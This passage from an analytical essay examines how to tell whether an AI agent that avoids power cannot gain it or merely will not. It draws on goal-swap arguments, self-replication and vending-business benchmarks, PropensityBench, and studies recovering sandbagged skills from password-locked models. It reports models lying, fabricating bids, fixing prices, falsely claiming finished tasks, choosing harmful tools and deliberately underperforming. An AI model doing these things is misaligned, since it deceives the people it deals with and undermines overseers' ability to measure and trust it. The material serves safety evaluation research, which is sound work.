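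Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give an example from Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Suppose a learning program gets 1 point for being at the starting position and nothing for anything else. Any reasonable program will learn the best possible policy, which is to stay put. Now suppose the program gets the point for finishing the game instead. Most learning programs of the time would have failed because they explored too poorly to come across the reward. DQN, a well-known program from 2015, couldn't learn to leave the first room.

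Weak and strong programs are equally good at staying put in the temple, just as they are at never gaining power. The difference between them appears only when the reward changes. In this example, though, the reward changes before training, so each program can explore the temple in pursuit of the new reward. A trained agent that had learned only to stand still would not know the temple's layout, and swapping its goal would not teach it the layout.

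### Agents with a goal to replace, and agents without one

Turner and Tadepalli have a precise term for what a goal swap requires. Let θ be the setting that controls a decision-maker, such as the points it gets for each outcome, and let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The decision-maker is retargetable from A to B if there is a way φ of rearranging the setting such that, for every θ:

if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ)

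Here p(A | θ) is the probability that the decision-maker ends up with an outcome in A when the setting is θ. Wherever the decision-maker favours A, the same rearrangement makes it favour B.

Turner and Tadepalli use the example of Pac-Man, who can be eaten by a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. If the ghost is worth 10 points, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a Pac-Man that maximises points will let the ghost eat him. If the values of the ghost and the cherry are swapped, he survives. Of the six ways to assign the three values, two lead to death and four to survival. Turner and Tadepalli generalise this count to argue that retargetable decision-makers will seek power under most settings, because staying alive and gaining power keep more outcomes within reach. On this argument, an agent that declines power is an exception, and it would seek power under many nearby settings.

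They contrast this with a "stubborn" rule that chooses the ghost whatever the setting. Like the reflex in our gridworld, the stubborn rule behaves the same when its goal is swapped. But retargetability doesn't prove skill. A rule that picks one of the three outcomes at random also satisfies the definition, because it never favours the ghost over the other two combined and so has no such preference to reverse. Experimenters should check that an agent's conduct changes with the goal.

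Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability in trained systems as a property of the training process, which takes a reward and produces a policy. They speculate that better training processes will be more retargetable, since a good one can teach an agent to do many different things. An agent produced by such a process may still be hard to retarget once training ends. They also note that an agent trained on a reward may not end up with that reward as its goal, so changing the reward is not the same as changing the agent's goal.

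In 2022, John Wentworth proposed changing the goal inside a trained system in his post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget The Search*. He wanted to make AI systems safe by giving them good goals. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* describes the procedure as finding the system's internal concept of the desired target, finding the process inside it that searches for plans, and connecting the search to the concept. A test for a handicapped agent would use the same procedure in a simulation, with power as the target.

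One advantage of using an agent averse to power for this test is that it probably already has some concept of power. But that concept may be cruder than ours. If the trading agent understands power only as "a share above 30%", reversing its goal will produce an agent that buys 31% of the copper and ignores the exchange's computers.

Whether we can swap an agent's goal depends on how the agent works. We can build three agents that all take the detour in our gridworld. One of them plans using a map and a list of rewards, so changing one reward is enough to send it to the control room.

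The scoring agent has no map. It stores one number for each square, the total it expects to earn by entering that square and continuing from there, and always moves to the neighbouring square with the highest number. If experimenters raise only the control room's number, the agent still takes the detour, because its route never passes one of the room's doors. They also have to raise the number for the square to the left of the room, because that square now leads somewhere valuable. The agent can't work this out without a map, so the experimenters must either do it themselves or let the agent explore the building again.

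The habit agent stores only a move for each square, such as "at the start, go up", so it has no goal to replace. Experimenters could send it into the control room by changing two of its moves, but they would be giving it a new habit. Describing this agent as able but unwilling would be misleading, since no part of it could find a way to the control room.

Real systems are likely to be mixtures. *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to find and change the goals of a small agent trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) in a simple open-ended environment. The investigators concluded that the agent had goal-dependent reflexes that they could at least partly redirect, but they found no long-range reasoning that they could point at a new goal.

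Efficiency is one reason to expect mixtures. *Orthogonality is Expensive* summarises an argument that a fully general planner, able to take any goal, is too inefficient to be the normal case, because specialised routines can handle recurring situations with less computation. A chess program such as Stockfish looks ahead through possible moves, but it also relies on shortcuts for judging which side is winning. If its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible, it could still look ahead, but its shortcuts would be wrong for the new goal. It would play the new game much worse than a program built for that game.

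A power-averse agent with good shortcuts for its own job may do badly after a goal swap for the same reason. Its failure would be evidence that it isn't yet good at gaining power, but only weak evidence that its general planning is poor, since it would be planning with the wrong shortcuts.

### Taylor's case that goals and intelligence are entangled

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor doubts that advanced agents divide neatly into a goal and everything else. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), she rejects both Arbital's strong orthogonality thesis and the opposite view, that all agents converge on the same goals as they become more intelligent. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same ones.

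One of her arguments concerns the relation between beliefs and values. On the standard model, an agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(w) · U(a, w)

where P(w) is the probability it gives to the world being in state w, and U(a, w) is how much it values the result of doing a in that state. We can change the probabilities and then rescale the values to compensate, and the agent will make the same choices.

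Suppose an agent can accept control of a rival's warehouse, which may turn out well or badly, and that declining is worth 0. The agent thinks the two outcomes are equally likely and values them at 4 and −10. The expected value of accepting is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3, so it declines. A second agent gives the good outcome a probability of 80% but values the outcomes at 2.5 and −25. Its expected value is 0.8 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 25 = −3, so it declines too. If we rescale the values of every other option in the same way, the two agents will always make the same choice.

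Taylor concludes that we can't infer an agent's values from its conduct, and that if it is implausible that intelligence is independent of beliefs, its independence from values is suspect too. However, a goal swap can distinguish the two agents in this example. If we give both agents new values of 1 for the good outcome and −2 for the bad one, the first agent has an expected value of −0.5 and declines, while the optimist has an expected value of 0.4 and accepts. The first agent's reluctance came partly from pessimism about its chances, which may be a weakness in its planning.

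The goal-swap reply works only if we can change an agent's beliefs and values separately, and Taylor's other arguments are meant to show that we often can't do this with real agents. One is that when an agent learns enough to rethink what counts as a paperclip, or as power, its reasoning helps shape its goal.

Taylor also discusses logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. Some of these statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and the algorithm keeps adjusting its opinions about them to fit its other opinions, even though one might expect these opinions to stay fixed, as values are supposed to. The human brain seems similarly untidy to her, since reflection and conversation can change what people care about.

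Taylor describes her case as intuitive, not mathematically rigorous. Most of it concerns what happens to an agent's values as it becomes more intelligent, whereas a goal swap changes an agent's goals at one moment and is meant to leave its intelligence unchanged. So her arguments don't show that a swap is impossible, but they do give us reason to expect that a clean swap will be hard to perform in an advanced agent, and that some changes we call changes of goal will also alter its knowledge or planning.

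She takes up that problem in *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* (2025). She agrees that we shouldn't measure every agent against one fixed goal, since an agent that is brilliant at making paperclips isn't stupid just because it makes few staples. She proposes that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve things useful for almost any goal, such as harnessing energy.

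This is a fair measure for comparing a paperclip maker with a staple maker, because both want energy. But it has the same fault as Legg and Hutter's measure when applied to an agent that declines power. Taylor accepts that some goals, such as dying as fast as possible, make an agent unintelligent by her measure. If we are asking whether aversion to power makes an agent less capable, though, a measure that counts power as intelligence makes the answer yes by definition.

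A commenter on the essay suggests that an agent is more intelligent the more goal states it can reach. Taylor replies that a paperclip maker might be unable to reach states without many paperclips. She adds that if it divides into a "goal module" and a "rest of the agent module", the rest of the agent could reach many different states even though the whole agent couldn't. For an agent that divides this way, a goal swap tests the rest of the agent.

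Some changes to an agent also change its intelligence. Taylor imagines adding a fixed routine that, under some conditions, makes an agent dig a ditch and fill it in again. This changes what the agent does, but it also makes the agent worse at nearly everything. She suggests working backwards. The method in *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* is to choose a type of agent and a measure of intelligence, find equally intelligent agents of that type, and see whether the remaining differences between them look like differences in goals.

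For a power-averse agent, the method needs a measure that doesn't depend on power, and predictive accuracy is a good candidate. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* explains that we can score predictions without knowing what the predictor wants, by taking the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose an agent gives an 80% chance that the copper price will rise before a goal swap and 60% after it, on the same information, and the price rises. Its score drops from −0.22 to −0.51. One such drop could be chance, but a consistent fall over hundreds of questions would suggest that the swap had damaged the agent's knowledge.

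Experimenters should make this comparison soon after the swap. Good prediction takes planning, because a predictor has to decide which experiments to run and what to think about. An agent with a new goal will start to learn different things, so the longer they wait, the more its knowledge will reflect that goal.

### Is it the same agent afterwards?

Someone could object that swapping an agent's goals produces a different agent, even if its knowledge stays intact. A Luther who wanted to recant, for example, would hardly be the same person. If an agent's deepest commitments make it the agent it is, then the agent in the control room is a replacement, and its success doesn't show what the original could do.

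The objection has some force if we want to praise or blame the agent, but capability is different because it seems to belong to the parts of the agent that the swap leaves alone. A person can learn to drive before deciding where to go, and a driver who changes her destination keeps the same skill. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) makes the related argument that an agent which abandons or changes its goal does not thereby fail to take a necessary means to any goal it has. If that is right, an agent can change its goal without any lapse in its skill at choosing means.

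Harding and Sharadin's convention treats a model as the same if its goal is swapped in the prompt, and as a new model if the goal is swapped in the parameters. But this convention is about what to call the same model, and thieves who planned to change the agent's goal would be interested in the result either way.

We still need to limit which changes count, since any agent could gain power if experimenters replaced all of it with something that could. Requiring the change to be small is not enough, because the habit agent can't plan at all, yet it needs only two altered moves to reach the control room.

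A better test is to see how widely a single change affects an agent's behaviour. Suppose we alter both agents and then start them in the fourth square of the top row. The planning agent goes down and then left into the control room, because it can find a route from anywhere on its map. The habit agent still delivers the parcel, because nobody altered its moves for that part of the building. When a single change of goal produces competent behaviour in situations that the experimenters never considered, most of the competence must have come from the original agent.

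### Why payment is no substitute for a swap

Offering the agent a bonus would avoid the problem of sameness, because it gives the agent a reason to act differently without changing its goal. This works in the gridworld if the agent's aversion is an ordinary penalty. The direct route scores −94 and the detour scores 4, so a bonus of more than 98 points for entering the control room will bring the agent through it. We then learn both that the agent can get there and how strong its aversion is.

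If the prohibition is absolute, the agent rules out every route through the control room before comparing the scores of the rest. A million-point bonus for going through the control room makes no difference, because the agent never counts it.

The payment test, in which we imagine aliens paying people to make paperclips, avoids this problem because the people have no rule against making paperclips. Taylor points out that the story works by changing their beliefs. They still want what they always wanted, but now believe paperclips will bring it about. She suggests imagining that the payment comes in the far future, perhaps in another universe, so that wanting paperclips for the payment becomes more like wanting them for their own sake.

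The story depends on exchanging beliefs for values, and an absolute prohibition blocks that exchange. We can represent the prohibition as an infinite penalty, which stays infinite when multiplied by any positive number, so no change in the agent's beliefs about the benefits of power can outweigh it. The agent will enter the control room only if it is certain that the room is something else, and then it isn't knowingly taking power.

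Experimenters may still be able to motivate some agents to take power by using the goals they already have. They could convince an agent that if it stays out of the control room today, its owner will put it in charge of three control rooms tomorrow. An agent that wants as little power as possible over its lifetime should then go in, and experimenters could see how well it does without changing its goal. But an agent that treats entering the room as forbidden, whatever happens later, will take the detour and end up with all three.

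## What it shows when a model seeks power on instruction

The easiest way to find out whether an agent could gain power is to tell it to try. Experimenters can do this with a sentence in the prompt, whereas to swap a goal inside a trained network they have to find the goal first.

We learn more when an agent succeeds than when it fails. The instruction "corner the market" doesn't include a method, so an agent that regularly succeeds, as Agent A did, must already have had most of the skill. An agent that fails may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, misunderstood the instruction or failed on purpose.

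The result also depends on what experimenters count as success. Some studies of power-seeking score what a model proposes to do, and others score what it achieves.

### A suffix for or against power

In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (January 2026), Jakub Hoscilowicz scored proposals in 76 written scenarios that might tempt an AI system to avoid shutdown, break into a computer, copy itself, evade monitoring or deceive someone. Hoscilowicz added one of two short suffixes to each prompt. One told the model to prioritize completing its objective without interruption and to keep control of the resources it needed. The other told it to be open and obey human overrides, and forbade conduct such as deception and resisting shutdown.

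Six versions of Qwen3, a family of open models, answered the prompts. They came in two sizes, about 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Each size had a base model trained only to predict text, an Instruct model tuned to follow instructions, and a Thinking model tuned for longer reasoning. Another language model, GPT-5.2, then judged one response to each prompt. It labelled a response as power-seeking (the study's word is "convergence") if it proposed or endorsed conduct of the kinds listed above.

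| Model | Labelled power-seeking, suffix for | Labelled power-seeking, suffix against | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.91% | 23.53% | 42.38 |
| 4B Instruct | 71.83% | 4.23% | 67.60 |
| 4B Thinking | 81.69% | 9.86% | 71.83 |
| 30B Base | 60.00% | 25.35% | 34.65 |
| 30B Instruct | 81.69% | 2.82% | 78.87 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.24% | 4.23% | 69.01 |

The 30B Instruct model changed the most, from 81.69% to 2.82%. These percentages correspond to 58 and 2 responses out of 71, so GPT-5.2's labels for a few of the 76 scenarios seem to be missing. Under the suffix against power, the model refused on safety grounds in about 20% of its responses. In most of the others, it did the task without proposing to seek power.

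The base models moved much less. Hoscilowicz points out that base models follow instructions less reliably, so their smaller gaps don't mean they have firmer inclinations.

These results are good evidence that a sentence or two can change a model's propensity, but poor evidence about its capability. GPT-5.2 judged whether a response proposed or endorsed such conduct, not whether the plan would work, and a model can write that it would copy itself to a backup server without knowing how. If the label tracked skill at gaining power, we would also expect larger models to score higher, but the 4B Thinking model tied with the 30B Instruct model for the highest score and came out about 8 points above the 30B Thinking model.

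The study also compares the two suffixes only with each other, not with an unaltered prompt, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap.

### Scoring what a model gets done

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, has studied whether models could copy themselves across the internet, which would give them computing power that their developers don't control. AISI's *RepliBench* scores whether models succeed at tasks from four parts of this process: obtaining the model's own parameters, acquiring money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping access to those machines. In one of the 20 evaluations, a model has to open an account with a cloud-computing provider. In another, it has to get past an identity check with a fabricated ID card and a matching selfie.

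AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%. A model can't pass these tests by endorsing replication, so the rise is evidence of growing ability.

AISI nevertheless judged that the models of the time were unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions. The tests were simplified and controlled, while a real attempt would require a model to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each of the four parts, its chance of completing all four would be 0.6⁴, or about 13%, even if nobody was looking for it. The tested models were best at getting money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running.

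AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate themselves without a prompt. The models could do some parts of replication when asked, such as renting computing power, so their restraint on those parts looks like unwillingness or lack of interest. But inability could equally explain why they didn't attempt replication as a whole.

Some of the failures are hard to interpret because the models didn't fully attempt the tasks. AISI saw models claim to have finished a task without taking any action, refuse to continue once they noticed that the environment was simulated, and skip steps that seemed ethically dubious. AISI treats failure on the component tasks as evidence that a model probably can't replicate. This is reasonable when the model attempts the tasks, but a model that skips a step on ethical grounds may be able to perform it.

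### A shop that closed itself

Money is a simple measure of power, and running a business is a natural test of whether a model can acquire it. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each model had to order stock, set prices and pay its fees. The benchmark comes from Andon Labs, which tests AI systems by having them run businesses.

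Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the machine well in its best run, but in its shortest run it couldn't get its products into the machine. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, warned an imaginary executive team that the business was about to collapse, and formally announced that the business was closing. Later it sent an emergency message complaining about fees charged after the closure.

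A strict test for trying would wrongly discard the rest of this run once the model closes its shop and is no longer trying to make money. The model stopped because it had lost track of its situation, and keeping track is part of running a business. When a task lasts for months, evaluators should distinguish a model that declines the task from one that attempts it but becomes incoherent.

### The over-generous shopkeeper

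Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic then tested a model in a real shop. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. Its instructions were to generate profits by stocking popular products. It could search the web, write to suppliers, take notes and change prices, and it talked to customers through the office messaging system.

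Anthropic describes several kinds of mistake, only some of which look like unwillingness. Staff talked the shopkeeper into handing out discount codes, and it gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. The shopkeeper agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Refusing a discount takes very little business skill. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too ready to grant requests.

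Some of the shopkeeper's mistakes, though, look like inability rather than generosity. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the shopkeeper replied that it would keep the request in mind. Selling the drink would have pleased the customer and earned the shop up to $85, so a generous shopkeeper had as much reason to accept as a greedy one. For a time the shopkeeper also told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up.

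Other mistakes could have either cause. The shopkeeper sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without doing any research. It may have been too eager to please or not known how to price an unusual item. The return of the discounts is also ambiguous, because Anthropic found that the model had trouble with memory and may have forgotten its plan.

So the shopkeeper could have earned more by saying no to its customers, but nobody knows whether it could have made a profit, because its final balance doesn't separate the money it gave away from the money it didn't know how to make.

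### New instructions, tools and models

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes how the company and Andon Labs improved the shop. They replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewrote its instructions, and gave it a web browser, customer records and reminders. They also made sure it could always see what it had paid for each item. Weeks with a loss became rare.

One of the most effective changes, according to Anthropic, was a procedure requiring the shopkeeper to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic. The shopkeeper evidently could do the research but had not been doing it unprompted. However, the procedure also supplied a piece of planning that a good shopkeeper would have come up with on its own.

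A less successful change was to appoint a second AI agent as chief executive to press the shopkeeper for results. The executive announced a minimum margin of 50% and urged the shopkeeper to "Build the empire." Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which brought in no revenue. Anthropic suspects the business became profitable despite the executive.

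GPT-5.2, the judge in Hoscilowicz's study, scored only what a model endorsed. A judge that scored the executive this way would have found it very ambitious, but the executive's decisions were much softer than its messages. The generosity also seems to have moved from discounts to refunds, as we would expect if both agents were still inclined to please but had lost one way to do it. Anthropic traces many of the problems to the models' training to be helpful, which led them to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

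The second phase doesn't show what the first shopkeeper could have done, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together. The job also became easier as staff grew tired of haggling. A cleaner experiment would keep Claude Sonnet 3.7 and its tools and add only an instruction to refuse every discount. If the shop became profitable, the model's generosity had been the main obstacle. If the model obeyed and still lost money, we should conclude that it lacked some of the skill needed to run the shop profitably.

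### Is the honest trader poorer because it is honest?

Andon Labs later released a harder simulation, which lasts a year and includes dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported a record of $11,182, about 18% of that estimate. Scruples are a poor explanation for the gap, since Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids and broke agreements with rival agents.

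Two earlier Anthropic models behaved differently in these simulations. Claude Opus 4.7 lied and sought control over competitors. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, its successor, did neither, though it still fixed prices occasionally. Opus 4.8 also earned much less, apparently because of its restraint.

The details point to a different cause. Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. It accepted prices about twice those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and it often left its machine nearly empty. An honest trader doesn't have to do any of these things. Anthropic also found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent tests, including tests of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.

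Part of the problem was the reasoning-effort setting. When Andon Labs reduced it from "Max" to "High", Opus 4.8 did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. At "Max" it produced about five times as much reasoning, so it had to condense its working memory more than twice as often. Andon Labs thinks this made it forget things. If so, an evaluator who tried only "Max" would have underestimated the model's ability.

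Willingness to misbehave didn't guarantee profits either. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that lied to a supplier, planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock, and started every price-fixing agreement in five runs against other models. It finished behind both Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which never accepted an offer to fix prices. Five runs are too few to show that restraint increases profits, but they count against the assumption that a trader who declines power must do worse.

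Some business failures have nothing to do with power. *AutoVend* (2026) tests whether agents can keep a network of vending machines stocked when every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a program that followed fixed rules for controlling inventory. There is no reason to think the models objected to restocking on principle, so their low scores are good evidence that they were bad at it.

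### Supplying the capability

PropensityBench reverses this design. Sehwag and colleagues give the model the capability through tools and score only whether it chooses the safe tool or the harmful one. The model is told that both tools achieve the same objective and is warned about the damage the harmful one would do. But the safe tool keeps returning errors, and messages put the model under growing pressure, such as a deadline, a shortage of resources or the prospect of more autonomy.

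The benchmark has 979 scenarios about cyberattacks, self-replication, and biological and chemical weapons, each with six kinds of pressure. Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool 79.0% of the time. Sehwag and colleagues stress that models often chose it even when they could not have carried out the action unaided. These models were willing but unable, the opposite of a capable agent that declines power. A developer who tested only their capability would have missed their willingness to cause harm.

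OpenAI's o4-mini chose harmful tools 15.8% of the time when the tools' names made the harm obvious, and 59.3% of the time when the names sounded harmless. In one scenario, the researchers renamed a tool for forcing "privilege escalation" (gaining access rights one isn't supposed to have) so that it seemed only to turn on direct access to some logs, but they kept the tool's description and the warning about its consequences. A refusal can therefore depend on a few alarming words, and an experimenter whose agent refuses to "seize control of the copper market" should ask again in ordinary business language.

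### Sorting refusals, failures and successes

The two designs work well together. Suppose a power-averse trading agent has never cornered a market. Experimenters instruct it to do so and give it a tool that buys up the whole supply in one step. If it uses the tool, the instruction has made it willing. They then take the tool away and repeat the instruction, so the agent has to find the sellers, hide its intentions and outbid its rivals by itself.

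| With the tool | Without the tool | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it | Succeeds repeatedly | Able, and previously unwilling |
| Uses it | Makes real attempts and fails | Willing once instructed, but unable |
| Uses it | Refuses | Objects to something in the method, such as deceiving sellers |
| Refuses | Refuses | Unwilling, with its ability unknown |
| Praises the plan but does nothing | Praises the plan but does nothing | The instruction changed its words and not its conduct |

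Repeated success without the tool proves that the agent has the ability, provided the prompt didn't contain the plan. Failure in real attempts is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. That evidence is stronger if the agent fails under several prompts and settings, can handle simpler trading tasks, and shows no sign of failing on purpose.

When an agent refuses, the reasons it gives should be examined. When Opus 4.8 turned down a price-fixing scheme, its written reasoning tended to mention the risk of punishment, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about ethics and integrity. Andon Labs takes this as a difference in motive. If that is right, experimenters could probably get Opus 4.8 to try price-fixing by telling it that the simulation's rules allow it, whereas an agent with an ethical objection might still refuse.

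Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud in its simulated business even when Andon Labs pressed it directly, although it was willing to lie and fix prices. The test didn't show how well it could have committed the fraud. When an agent refuses every version of an instruction, experimenters have measured only its propensity. To find out what it can do, they have to change the model itself.

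## Whether fine-tuning uncovers an ability or adds one

If instructions don't get an agent to try, experimenters can fine-tune it until it does. If it then corners the copper market, they have to decide whether it could already do so or learned how during fine-tuning. This is difficult because, with enough training, a model can learn almost any task within the limits of its size. Agent B failed when instructed to corner the market but succeeded in 88 of 100 rounds after heavy fine-tuning, and a network that had never seen a price might do as well after enough of the same training. Saying that an agent could do it after fine-tuning is therefore uninformative about the original agent unless we limit how much training counts.

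### The circle in the Codex definition

OpenAI needed such a limit when it studied whether Codex, a language model for writing code, sometimes wrote worse code than it could. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) counts a model as capable of a task if it has the capacity to do it, even a latent one. It is enough that someone can get the model to do the task by rewording the prompt, fine-tuning it on much less data than its original training used, altering its internal workings, or using some other technique that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities".

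Applying this account of capability to Agent C is circular. Agent C had the ability before fine-tuning if the fine-tuning drew on a latent ability rather than adding a new one, but whether the ability was latent is what we wanted to find out. The paper uses the account within a definition of misalignment, and acknowledges in a footnote that this definition has various problems.

The limit on data is more helpful, because we can measure a quantity of data without knowing what was latent. But "much less than the original training" can still be a lot. If a model's original training used 550 billion tokens, a thousandth of that is 550 million tokens, or roughly the text of 4,000 books. A person would learn about commodity trading by reading 4,000 books on it, so fine-tuning on that much text could add an ability rather than uncover one.

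OpenAI's own experiment avoided the problem by changing only the prompt. Codex had to solve 158 programming problems, sometimes after three worked examples with correct code and sometimes after three with subtle bugs. It wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. The correct examples didn't contain the solutions to the new problems, so Codex must already have been able to write the better code.

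The definition also counts a model as capable of X if it can do another task, Y, that we know requires X. For example, an agent that always keeps its share of the copper supply just under 30% seems to need to know how to work out that share. But we rarely know that a task requires a particular skill. An agent that never buys more than one lorryload a day might stay under 30% without calculating its share. Even if the agent does track its share, it may not be able to use that knowledge for anything except staying under the limit.

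### Training cost as evidence

Harding and Sharadin offer a way to avoid the circularity by treating a fine-tuned model as a new model. On their view, its success is better evidence about the old model if the fine-tuning took few resources compared with the original training. They also suggest that the amount of computation might measure how hard an ability is to elicit.

On this approach, we don't have to decide in advance whether training uncovers abilities or adds them. We measure how much training the agent needed and ask whether that amount is more likely if the agent was already able or if it wasn't. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that an agent can corner a market, and that 90% of able agents would reach 70 successes after light fine-tuning, but only 5% of unable agents would. If our agent reaches 70, the probability that it was already able rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or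 about 95%. Heavy fine-tuning might bring 99% of able agents and 95% of unable ones to the same score, in which case success would raise the probability only to 51%.

The calculation depends heavily on the 5%, the chance that an agent without the ability would learn the task from light fine-tuning. We can't get this number from the amount of training originally used. A model that has never ended its answers with the word "over" could learn to do so from a handful of examples, and nobody would conclude that it had a hidden ability. Success after light fine-tuning is good evidence of an existing ability only if a model that lacks the ability would need much more training to learn the same task.

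### Models with a known hidden skill

Researchers can measure how quickly a hidden skill comes back by hiding one deliberately. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained each model to copy a strong model's answers if the prompt began and ended with the password "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" and a much weaker model's answers if it didn't. Most of the prompts paired with weak answers contained a wrong password, so the model had to learn the right one.

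Because the password still worked, Greenblatt and colleagues knew that each model had the skill and how well it could perform. They could fine-tune the model without the password and see how much of the skill returned. Their main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining what was wrong with code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

A single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains much less information and is easier to memorise. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had nearly all of the skill.

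Training on one subject also tended to restore performance on others, even when each subject had its own password. This is stronger evidence than speed alone that fine-tuning uncovers an existing ability, because a model that improves at mathematics after seeing only solutions to coding problems can't have learned the mathematics from those solutions.

Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's answers, which contained nothing useful to learn. Accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The effect was too small to explain the main results, but it shows that training can partly unlock a model regardless of what the examples contain.

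Locked models trained on demonstrations from a mediocre model ended up better than that model but often well short of their own hidden performance. An evaluator who had only mediocre demonstrations would therefore have underestimated them. The same could easily happen with an agent that might be better at gaining power than anyone available to demonstrate it.

If experimenters lack good demonstrations, they can reward an agent for succeeding. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had a locked model attempt 640 problems, trained it on 64 of its best answers, and repeated the process 50 times. This often recovered most of the skill, but only if the locked model sometimes succeeded at the start. It worked much less well for mathematics when the weak answers came from a model that was very bad at mathematics. A power-averse agent that never makes a real attempt would give the experimenters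 no successes to reward.

Ryan Greenblatt's team had hidden these skills by fine-tuning, which may be an unusually shallow way to hide them. Samyak Jain's team reported in 2023 that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities, and that further fine-tuning can quickly remove this wrapper. So Greenblatt's team also trained very small models that were locked from the start. Their task was to apply a sequence of simple functions to a string of digits, and without the password the models treated half of the 32 functions as having no effect. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had learned the functions before the lock was added.

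An agent that has avoided power throughout its training may therefore recover the skill, if it has it, more slowly than an agent that learned to decline power at the end. Recovery that takes two to four times as long would still be quick, but the result comes from a toy task. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that a real hidden skill may be harder to recover than the ones they studied, because their models had recently practised the tasks and a simple switch hid the skill.

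### Recovering a skill without retraining

Fine-tuning always leaves some doubt about what the model learned from the examples. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) removed most of this doubt in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* by leaving the parameters unchanged. They studied models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform on capability tests. Most of these models were password-locked.

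As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a position in a space with many dimensions. Le and colleagues recorded these positions for about 40 pairs of cases, with the model answering honestly in one case of each pair and sandbagging in the other. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the space. They then changed the position in that one direction only:

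h → h − (h·v)v + t*v

Here h is the current position, v is the direction (with length 1), and t* is the model's average position along v when it answers honestly. The middle term removes the component of h along v, and the last term replaces it with the honest average. Le and colleagues call this reference-grafting and did it at no more than five layers.

They tried it on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, using multiple-choice science questions. It recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and honest accuracy, about as much as fine-tuning did. For example, if a model answered 15% of questions correctly when locked and 95% when honest, recovering 98% of the gap would bring it to about 93%. Changing a random direction recovered almost none of the gap.

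In one of the models, the lock worked like a switch. The locked state was at −28 along v and the honest state at +68. As Le and colleagues moved the value from one to the other, accuracy stayed low until around +31, then rose steeply. Setting the value to 0, which works for some models, mostly failed for this one because 0 is below the point where accuracy rises.

Such a small change can hardly have contained the skill. Le and colleagues made the same change for every question, so it couldn't have carried information about which answer was right. Always pushing the model towards answer B would produce the right answer about a quarter of the time on a test with four options. In further trials with two models, two to five pairs were enough to find a direction that worked.

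The direction also carried over between subjects. Le and colleagues locked models on two sets of questions, found the direction using one set, and tested it on the other. A direction from school science recovered knowledge that the model was withholding about advanced biology, which the model could not have learned from school science questions. Across four sizes of model, recovery on the other subject averaged between 91% and 98%. The direction seems to represent that the model is withholding something, whatever the subject.

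This method requires a condition in which the agent already performs. Password-locked models have one, because experimenters can type the password. If an agent that declines power never tries to gain it in any condition, there is no honest state to copy. If it does try in some condition, we can test its ability there without grafting.

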